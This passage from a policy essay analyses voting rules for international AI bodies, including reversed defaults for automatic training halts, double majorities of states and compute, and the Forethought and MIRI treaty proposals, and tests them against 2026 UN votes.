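The World Trade Organization went furthest in reversing the burden. Under the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, members adopt a dispute panel's report within 60 days unless a party appeals or they decide by consensus not to adopt it. The same consensus test applies to appeal rulings and to permission to retaliate. Consensus exists when no member present formally objects to the proposed decision, so silent or absent members don't prevent a ruling from being rejected, though people often describe the rule as requiring every member to object. Any one member present can save the ruling by formally objecting to its rejection, and the winner of the case has every reason to do so.

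Appointments to the Appellate Body, which hears appeals, still need ordinary consensus. In June 2026 the United States blocked, for the 98th time, a request from 130 members to fill the body's vacancies (Kanth 2026, in *Trade*). Members cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses a case can keep the report from being adopted by appealing to a body with no judges. That month the EU told the other members that the WTO had not guaranteed binding, two-stage dispute resolution since December 2019 (EEAS, *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026*, 2026).

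An automatic AI halt would have the same weakness if members appointed its evaluators by an ordinary vote. A state that could not vote down a halt could refuse to appoint anyone to run the tests. One remedy is to keep evaluators in office until members agree on successors. The treaty would need a similar rule for the budget, perhaps carrying over the previous year's.

The draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, lets the director-general of a proposed agency act before any vote. Under Article III, the director-general may immediately change the limits on training, the size of the computing clusters the treaty covers or the boundaries of restricted research, if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it by majority. The article does not bar the director-general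 from issuing the same change again on the 31st day. To make it harder to get around a Council refusal this way, drafters could require new evidence for a second order.

Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It* uses several other defaults. A government must report training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in advance. If the agency does not reply within 30 days, the run is approved, although the agency can extend the period as often as it likes by giving notice. If a government finds a run above the limit, the run must stop and can resume only with the agency's approval. The agency can also pause a permitted run that shows worrying capabilities until it deems the run safe. This power, which has no deadline or vote attached, is probably the strongest default in the two articles.

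### Who gains when the burden moves

Reversed voting strengthens whoever makes the proposal. Under the EU's 2011 budget rules, a fine that the European Commission recommends for a eurozone government stands unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it. Seng and Biesenbender (2012) studied the reform proposals and concluded that this reversal would substantially strengthen the Commission's power to sanction governments. But the proposer can decline to use that power. In 2016, after Spain and Portugal missed their deficit targets, the Commission recommended fines of zero. A director-general who could start a halt would face similar pressure not to act from the countries whose companies would have to stop.

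The default also affects the compromise. In the earlier example, where A wanted a four-month halt and the state chamber wanted twelve months, the states could get just under eight if they drafted the motion. If the default were an indefinite halt instead of continued training, the states could get all twelve months, because A would prefer that to an indefinite halt. If A drafted the motion, it would get four months under either default. *A Political-Economic Analysis of the Antidumping Procedure in the European Union* (Crombez and Vangerven, 2014) similarly models duties on underpriced imports. When everyone has full information, the Commission picks the duty it likes best among those that a majority of member states prefer to the status quo.

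### Time limits and interim measures

A time limit means that a halt's supporters must win another vote to keep it. If a halt lapses after six months unless a double majority renews it, it survives 33 per cent of votes in which each member tosses a coin, compared with 67 per cent when opponents need a double majority to lift it. Renewal votes make members look at new evidence, but each one also lets A, or any four of the others, ask for something in exchange for a yes. Developers would also know the renewal date and could have a training run ready to start that day.

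The test-ban treaty makes an inspection fairly hard to begin, easy to continue and limited in length. Someone who fears a missed trigger more than a needless halt might prefer almost the opposite rule for AI, in which either majority can start a 30-day halt but only both together can extend it. In the seven-state body, 42 voting patterns would then produce a long halt, 44 a 30-day halt and 42 no halt.

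Both inspection treaties also save time by having officials start preparing before the council decides. An AI body could likewise require the developer to save a copy of the model and admit evaluators while members deliberate. Four days of debate would then delay the investigation less.

While the chambers disagree, the body could impose something narrower than a general halt. It could pause only the model that met the trigger, as Article IV of the draft treaty allows, or let existing training continue but forbid larger runs. Pausing one model would be less disruptive overall than a general halt, but it would hurt that model's developer more because its rivals could keep working. A company that expected such a pause would therefore have less reason to report an alarming test.

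Members may also want more time to negotiate without giving up the default. At a WTO meeting in April 2026, the parties to one dispute asked for time to keep consulting. The draft decision let members consider the panel's report later under the same reversed rule, unless either side appealed first. The United States supported the draft but again refused to support Appellate Body appointments, according to USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026).

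### Reconciling the two counts

When two legislative chambers disagree, they can send delegates to a joint committee. A state chamber and a compute chamber consist of the same governments, so the committee's delegates would have to come from the side that won each count. If A and B wanted a halt and the other five states did not, three delegates from each side could try to draft a shorter or narrower halt, which would still need both majorities. The test-ban treaty has a quicker procedure for its full conference. The president must defer a disputed vote for 24 hours and try to find consensus.

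If the committee fails to reach the required majority, a treaty can let the default stand or pass the question to someone else. EU governments often vote on genetically modified crops without reaching a qualified majority for or against. In June 2026, four votes in an appeal committee and three in an ordinary committee all ended in "no opinion". After the appeal votes, the file returned to the Commission, which said it would proceed with the next steps for approval. An AI body that used this rule would leave the hardest cases to its director-general, so governments would fight over that appointment.

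A third possibility is a deciding vote that cannot tie. Suppose the seven-state body settled disagreements by averaging each member's share of states and share of compute. A would have 37 per cent, B 17, C 11, D and E 9 each, and F and G 8 each. One side would always have more than half, so the body could never deadlock. There are 22 ways to divide the members so that A's camp has most of the compute and the other camp has most of the states. A's camp would win in 16 of them. A group without A would need B and at least four of the other five members to win. The deciding vote would in effect replace the double majority with a single weighted vote, and A would have little reason to compromise beforehand.

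### Abstention and absence

Governments that depend on the United States or China for chips or security may not want to vote against them. If quotas count all members, a government that abstains or stays away makes the default outcome more likely. Abstentions would stop an inspection under the test-ban treaty, whose Council must vote to approve one, but would let it proceed under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose Council must vote to block it.

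The two wordings can also give different results when a large member abstains. Suppose that A abstains, B, C and D vote for a halt, and E, F and G vote against it. Neither side has four states or half of the compute. Under "begin a halt if either majority wants it", no halt begins. Under "halt unless both majorities object", one does.

Counting only members present and voting removes this effect, but it makes a quorum necessary, and members can then defeat a motion by leaving. The draft treaty's Council has 15 members and a two-thirds quorum, so six members could let a director-general's emergency change lapse by staying away for 30 days. A treaty can prevent this by counting absent members towards the quorum once they have received notice of the meeting.

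### False alarms, missed crossings and the states that would have to stop

Those who want an automatic halt usually begin by arguing that members can end a needless halt but cannot undo a biological attack. Suppose, with invented figures, that a missed crossing does 100 units of harm, that a halt would prevent all of it, and that each month of needless halt does one unit of harm. A one-month halt is then worthwhile if the chance of a real crossing is above about 1 per cent (1/101), and a twelve-month halt if it is above about 11 per cent (12/112). The argument is therefore stronger for starting a halt automatically than for continuing one automatically.

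Critics can reply that many test results would indicate a 1 per cent chance. Developers might run fewer tests if every ambiguous result stopped their work, and governments might ignore a real alarm after several false ones. A halt would also prevent less harm than the example assumes if some countries stayed outside the treaty or trained in secret. These objections seem strongest where the trigger is vague. Where evaluators can check a result within a few weeks, a short halt does little harm, and its opponents would have to explain why they could not wait.

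Countries with frontier developers have more to lose if a halt begins automatically and votes are needed to lift it. In a 193-member body, the American share of compute would ordinarily let the United States block any halt that required a vote. To lift an automatic halt, the United States would need the support of 96 other governments, many of which would lose little while American companies waited. Those governments could ask for chips or money in return, much as Russia obtained forest credits before it ratified the Kyoto Protocol. Copying the inspection treaties' ban on voting by the accused would further weaken the American position, because the United States could not vote on an American model and China would hold more than a third of the remaining compute-weighted votes.

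American conduct at the WTO suggests how this might go. After operating under the reversed rule, the United States argued that members should adopt one appeal ruling only by "positive consensus", meaning only if nobody objected, according to the advocacy group Third World Network. It said the ruling had not complied with the dispute rules. Its stated complaint is about how disputes are handled, so this is not simply a large state resenting automatic decisions.

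Large states have accepted reversed defaults that they expected to apply to other states. Under the UN Security Council's 2015 resolution on Iran's nuclear programme, sanctions would return 30 days after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025. The sanctions returned, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. By analogy, the United States and China would find an automatic halt easier to accept if each expected the other's models to trigger it first, though at most one of them could be right.

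A short automatic halt that lapses unless both majorities vote to extend it may be the most that either side would accept. The United States would keep its veto over any extension, so each halt would delay its companies by at most 30 days, provided that the treaty barred a second halt on the same evidence. Thirty days might be too short for evaluators to settle a disputed result, especially if the developer were slow to give them access. The treaty could start the 30 days only when access began, which would also give the developer a reason to provide it quickly.

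## Published AI proposals and recent UN votes, counted

Researchers have published two sets of rules for international AI bodies that are precise enough to count votes under. In July 2026 governments signed an agreement to set up a new AI organisation, and that year they split over AI governance in two recorded UN votes. Calculations that need national shares of AI compute use Epoch AI's estimates by location, which put about 72 per cent in the United States, about 10 per cent in China and about 18 per cent elsewhere.

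### A project in which the United States holds 52 per cent

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains what is effectively a double majority, though it doesn't use the term. Forethought proposes that a group of mostly democratic governments build AGI together, defining AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, so the plan resembles a halt with one authorised exception. Forethought takes much of the design from Intelsat, the satellite organisation. Forethought calls the note work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

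The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip industry depends on. Each member's voting power would be based on its share of the equity.

| Holder | Share of equity | Can it vote? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| Eight other founders | 15% together | Yes |
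| All countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23% | Governments can, companies cannot |

Countries in good standing are those that have agreed not to train frontier models, whether or not they join. Half of their 10 per cent of the equity would be divided equally and half by population. India, with 18 per cent of the world's people, would receive about 0.9 per cent of the equity. The project's board would seat only countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment, so no country would get a seat from this reserve alone.

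A simple majority would settle most decisions, so the United States could decide them alone. Forethought accepts this because it makes American participation more likely and decisions faster. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or publishing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine).

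Suppose that governments buy all of the 23 per cent, that every share votes and that the eight smaller founders divide their 15 per cent equally. The smallest blocking coalitions are then:

| Blocking coalition | Why it can block |
|---|---|
| The United States | All the others together hold 48% of the votes and need 66.7% |
| Any four other founders | Only five of the nine founders remain |
| One, two or three other founders, with non-founders holding about 32, 30 or 28% | Together they hold more than a third of the votes |

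Four founders holding 7.5 per cent of the equity between them could block a decision. China, which Forethought would invite as a non-founding member, would find blocking much harder. If it bought the whole 23 per cent and every country in good standing voted with it, they would have 33 per cent, a third of a point short of a block, and would still need one founder to join them.

#### Two-thirds of what?

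Companies could buy some or all of the 23 per cent, but their shares would carry no votes. The quota then depends on whether two-thirds means two-thirds of all equity or only of the equity that can vote. The table also shows what happens if the 10 per cent reserve does not vote.

| Who owns the 23% | Does the reserve vote? | Quota is two-thirds of | US share of that total | Votes the US needs from others |
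|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | Yes | All equity | 52% | 14.7 of 48 points |
| Companies | Yes | All equity | 52% | 14.7 of 25 points |
| Companies | No | All equity | 52% | 14.7 of 15 points |
| Companies | Yes | Voting equity (77 points) | 67.5% | None |
| Companies | No | Voting equity (67 points) | 77.6% | None |

If the quota is a share of voting equity, the United States can meet it alone. It would start with two-thirds of the votes, because Forethought proposes selling the 23 per cent in stages and unsold shares presumably have no votes. If the reserve votes, the United States keeps its two-thirds only while governments own no more than one of the 23 percentage points.

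If the quota is instead a share of all equity, unused shares count against every motion, as the emissions of absent countries did under the Kyoto Protocol. If companies own the 23 per cent and the reserve does not vote, the nine founders together hold 67 per cent and need 66.7, so any founder with more than a third of a percentage point could block every major decision.

The six-founder requirement limits the United States' power when it meets the equity quota alone, because it would still need five of the other eight founders. If all nine founders voted by coin toss, a major decision would pass in 93 of 512 voting patterns, or 18 per cent. The United States would have a preventive power of 100 per cent, and each other founder 38 per cent.

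The draft treaty in Forethought's appendix omits this requirement and requires only two-thirds of the vote share, although Forethought presents it as a fuller version of the same proposal. In the two versions where the United States holds more than two-thirds of voting equity, the other founders would lose all power over major decisions. The appendix counts amendments to the treaty as major decisions, so the United States could also rewrite the voting rule. The omission is probably an oversight, and one sentence would correct it.

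#### Decisions that escape the stricter rule

The appendix lists more major decisions than the main proposal. It adds, for example, the choice of AI company and which countries are in good standing. It doesn't list the limit on training outside the project, which starts at 10²⁷ operations. The draft lets the organisation change this limit over time, so the United States could apparently raise or lower it with its 52 per cent. Amending the treaty would take two-thirds, but changing the limit may not count as an amendment, because the treaty already lets the organisation do it.

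The draft also has something close to a capability trigger. If there is doubt about whether the project has achieved AGI, an expert committee decides. The treaty is interim, and members must agree a permanent one within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner, so a finding made before 2040 would bring the renegotiation forward. The draft does not specify how the committee is appointed, and appointments are not on the list of major decisions. A government content with its 52 per cent could therefore choose the people who decide when the five-year period begins.

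Forethought's proposal relies on physical safeguards as well as votes. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that decrypting them would require six founders. Those six need not include the United States, so the American veto over the vote would not extend to the weights.

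Four founders could also keep the weights locked after losing a vote. These safeguards are useful mainly if the United States tries to take over the project, which is the case Forethought designed them for. They would not help against a lawful decision the United States made with its own votes, though a founder could still use a kill switch to shut down the data centres.

Forethought defends the American majority by arguing that the United States or its companies would otherwise probably develop AGI without any partners, so even a weak check is an improvement. It also admits that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population. A critic could add that governments outside the group would give up frontier training in return for profits, access to models and promises about their sovereignty, with little or no vote on whether the project keeps those promises.

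### Two governments that must both agree

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause a catastrophe. Their proposed agreement would ban large training runs from the day it took effect, so the ban would stay in place if the council deadlocked.

The United States and China would be the Executive Council's only initial members and would decide everything by consensus. This is the smallest possible double majority, with two chambers of one member each. A motion passes in only one of the four possible voting patterns, so the passage probability is 25 per cent, and each government has a preventive power of 100 per cent.

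Other states could join the Council later, although according to MIRI's *Summary* it may "perhaps ultimately" consist of the same two governments. If each member's vote is an independent coin toss, each new member halves the probability that a proposal passes under consensus, to 12.5 per cent with three members and 3 per cent with five. A new member whose preferences lay between those of Washington and Beijing would be absorbed, blocking nothing that the other two both wanted.

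The consensus rule covers what the draft calls "proactive" decisions by the Council. The technical body that runs the agreement can also make decisions, which either government can veto. If a government stays silent, a proposal that needs consensus fails, but a decision by the technical body stands. Routine changes to technical definitions would therefore be easier to make than changes of policy, even though the same two governments control both.

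Individual training runs would face a stricter test. Anyone in a member country who wanted to train a model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site. A French laboratory, for instance, could not begin if either refused, and France would have no vote.

Consensus also gives each government a veto over investigations of itself. Article III makes the Council responsible for approving challenge inspections and exempts none of its proactive decisions from consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. The same problem arises when the Council arbitrates disputes or confirms violations. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accused state cannot vote on whether an inspection goes ahead.

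MIRI answers that neither government would have to rely on the Council. Each would continue to monitor the other with its own intelligence agencies, and the agreement would authorise members to respond to credible evidence of a superintelligence project with sanctions or, as a last resort, cyber or military action. The Council would review any use of force for necessity and proportionality, but either of the two governments could veto criticism of its own attack. This arrangement may suit two powers that distrust each other, but it offers much less to a third country, which lacks their intelligence agencies and veto.

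The Council chooses the head of the technical body for a four-year term, so a disagreement over the successor could leave the post empty. The ban would remain in force, but nobody could tighten it quickly, because only the head can make emergency changes to the training limits.

An earlier draft treaty has many of the same articles but very different voting rules. Its 15-member Council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected from the world's regions. If the Council does not reach consensus on a matter of substance within 24 hours, a majority of members present and voting decides.

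| | Two-member Council | Fifteen-member Council |
|---|---|---|
| Needed to pass a change | Both governments | Eight votes if all 15 members vote |
| Passage probability | 25% | 50% |
| Preventive power of the United States | 100% | 21% |
| Compute held by the least-equipped group that can pass a change | About 82% | Possibly almost none |
| Vote for states outside the Council | None | One each in a conference that elects members and adopts the budget |

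In the larger Council, eight of the ten elected members could change the limit on training over the objections of all five permanent members. The United States and China would be unlikely to accept that. The two-member version avoids this problem by dropping the state chamber. Selected governments could attend some of its meetings and see sensitive information, but they could not vote. Neither draft includes a double majority of states and compute, which would be an intermediate option.

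### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). More countries followed, including Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam on 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November, WAICO had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to approve the agreement (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026).

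A search found neither the World AI Cooperation Organization's voting rule nor the text of its founding agreement. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental body that aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) adds that the body will follow the purposes of the UN Charter and a vision of extensive consultation. That language would fit decision by consensus and several other rules equally well.

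The possible rules would give China very different amounts of power. With one vote per state, 20 of the 38 members could pass a motion and China would have no veto. In a chamber with votes weighted by compute, China would probably be a dictator, because the other 37 members would together need more than a tenth of the world's compute to outweigh it. All countries except the United States and China have only about 18 per cent, and that includes the share of the European Union, which is outside the organisation. A country with many data centres, such as a Gulf state, could change this if it joined.

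China would thus have roughly the position in WAICO that the United States would have in Forethought's project. But even if all of WAICO's members agreed, they would control at most 28 per cent of the world's compute, and probably much less. A WAICO training halt would not cover the United States, where most of the chips are.

### February 2026: 117 votes to 2

According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI by consensus in August 2025. Six months later, the United States requested a recorded vote on appointing the panel's 40 members. The United Nations record lists 117 votes in favour, 2 against (the United States and Paraguay) and 2 abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The other 72 member states did not vote.

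Knowing which 117 governments voted in favour would not change the compute result. All countries other than the United States together hold about 28 per cent of AI compute, so the appointment would have failed to win a majority of compute even if all 192 other governments had voted for it. Using a different source for the figures would make little difference, because estimates based on known sites or on owners' nationality also give the United States more than 70 per cent.

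Other second counts would probably have produced a different result. The United States pays 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget and has 4 per cent of the world's population. According to the Associated Press, American allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel alongside Russia, China and many developing countries. Those governments pay most of the remaining 78 per cent, so the appointment would very likely have passed a count weighted by budget contributions.

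The clauses that weaken a lone veto would have helped only if drafters had worded them carefully. If a compute veto had required at least three objecting states, it would have failed if only votes against counted as objections, because two states voted no. If abstentions also counted, as they do in the EU Council, Tunisia and Ukraine would have raised the number of objectors to four, enough even for the EU's own clause. Ukraine would then have helped block a panel it supported, since it had abstained because of one Russian nominee.

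If the treaty capped American weight at 40 per cent and scaled up everyone else in proportion, the supporters would have needed states with more than 23.3 of the remaining 28 points of compute. China has about ten. Whether the others had enough depends on which large hosts of data centres were among the 72 states that did not vote, so the full roll call is needed to determine the result.

The 117 states that voted in favor are a majority of all 193 members, which takes 97, but they fall 12 short of two-thirds. A motion with only two opponents would therefore have failed under a rule requiring two-thirds of all members, because of absences. Some absences may be involuntary, since a member loses its Assembly vote when its unpaid dues reach two years' contributions. Under a quota based on total membership, its missing vote would have the same effect as a no.

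### November 2026: 79 votes to 57

The Assembly's Second Committee, where all 193 members can discuss economic and development questions, voted in November on a Russian draft about AI governance. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The draft covers only non-military AI. It affirms the UN's role in discussing it and supports the work of the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) dates the vote to 24 November, a day before the UN's press release.

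The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), relying on the UN's press release, gives 47 abstentions. Russian reports, including Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН*, give 42. The difference does not affect the tests below, because abstentions either are not counted or have the same effect as absences.

No full roll call was available by late November. The previous session's roll calls were published on 9 December in the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee* (2025), which named the states on each side of each vote. Press accounts name some of the states that took a side on the Russian draft. China, India, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Qatar voted in favour, according to Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026). EconoTimes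 adds Mexico, lists Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland among the opponents, and reports objections from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the European Union.

| Rule | February appointment, 117–2 | November draft, 79–57 |
|---|---|---|
| More votes for than against | Passes | Passes |
| Two-thirds of votes for and against | Passes (80 needed) | Fails (91 needed) |
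| Majority of all 193 members | Passes (97 needed) | Fails, 18 short |
| Two-thirds of all 193 members | Fails, 12 short | Fails, 50 short |
| Majority of AI compute | Fails, with at most 28% | Fails, with at most 28% |
| Stands unless majorities of both states and compute reject it | Stands | Stands |

The November draft passes only one of the tests in the table that require votes in favour, the committee's own rule. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said that most delegations did not believe the arguments of the countries trying to delay decisions. According to UN figures, 79 of the 183 participating delegations (43 per cent) voted for the draft.

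The supporters held between about 12 per cent of compute, the combined share of China and India, and 28 per cent. Their true share must be well below 28 per cent, because the opponents included Japan and apparently most of Europe. The American share alone settles the result. Without the United States, about 28 points would remain and the supporters would need more than 14, so the votes of countries such as the Gulf states and Malaysia could decide it.

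The draft would probably win a majority if votes were weighted by population. China and India have 35 per cent of the world's people, so the other 77 supporters, including Brazil, Mexico and Egypt, would need to add just over 15 points to pass 50 per cent. The draft would probably fail if votes were weighted by contributions to the UN, since the objecting governments include most of the largest contributors apart from China.

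The last row of the table reverses the burden, so that a decision stands unless both chambers reject it. In both votes the opponents had enough compute to reject the decision but not enough states, so both decisions would have survived. A designer can therefore get either result from the same ballots by choosing which side must win both chambers, without changing what either chamber counts.

### How the published proposals would have handled these votes

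The United States and China were on opposite sides both times, so the two-member Council would have adopted neither text. The disputes were over modest matters, the membership of an advisory panel and the wording of a nonbinding resolution, which suggests that consensus between these two governments might be rare. Scher and his colleagues could answer that both governments would have more reason to agree about superintelligence because they would see it as a threat to themselves, a claim that neither UN vote tests.

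In Forethought's project, the United States would have vetoed both texts. In February the other eight founders apparently supported the panel, so it would have met the requirement for six founders and failed only because of the American veto. In November at least seven of those eight seem to have opposed the Russian draft, so it would have failed the requirement even without a veto. The other founders would need the requirement most when the United States wanted something they opposed, and neither vote was such a case.

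The earlier draft treaty's 15-member Council would probably have approved the panel's appointment, since four of the five permanent members appear to have supported it and would have needed only four of the ten elected members to join them. On the Russian draft, Russia and China would have needed six of the ten, so the outcome would have depended on which countries held the elected seats.

### Why a binding vote would look different

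General Assembly resolutions on AI create no duty to stop training, so a government can support one without giving up much. The November debate also had little to do with whether AI is dangerous. Canada, Australia and New Zealand called their objections mainly procedural. The European Union thought the text tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured funds for poorer countries to take part in the next Global Dialogue. A vote on a halt would raise different concerns, so a government's position on the Russian draft is a poor guide to how it would vote on a halt.

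The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States opposed a resolution on military AI in 2025 after supporting an earlier version in 2024. The 2025 resolution passed by 166 votes to 5. Under a compute majority, the American vote alone would have passed the 2024 version and defeated the 2025 one.

The February vote is a poor guide to whether the United States would block an AI halt. The American delegate said that her country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. With that policy, the United States would be unlikely to join a body that could order a halt. If it did join, it would have accepted the body's purpose, presumably after something had changed its view of the risk, and might vote quite differently.

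Support among smaller states is no more secure. The shipping emissions plan was backed by 63 states in April 2025, but after the American threats only 49 voted against postponing it that October. If support for the scientific panel shrank by the same proportion in a binding vote, its 117 votes would fall to about 91, six short of a majority of all UN members. This is only an illustration, because the shipping vote was on a different question and the drop had several causes. But it shows that the state chamber could also fail to pass a motion that began with 117 supporters and two opponents.
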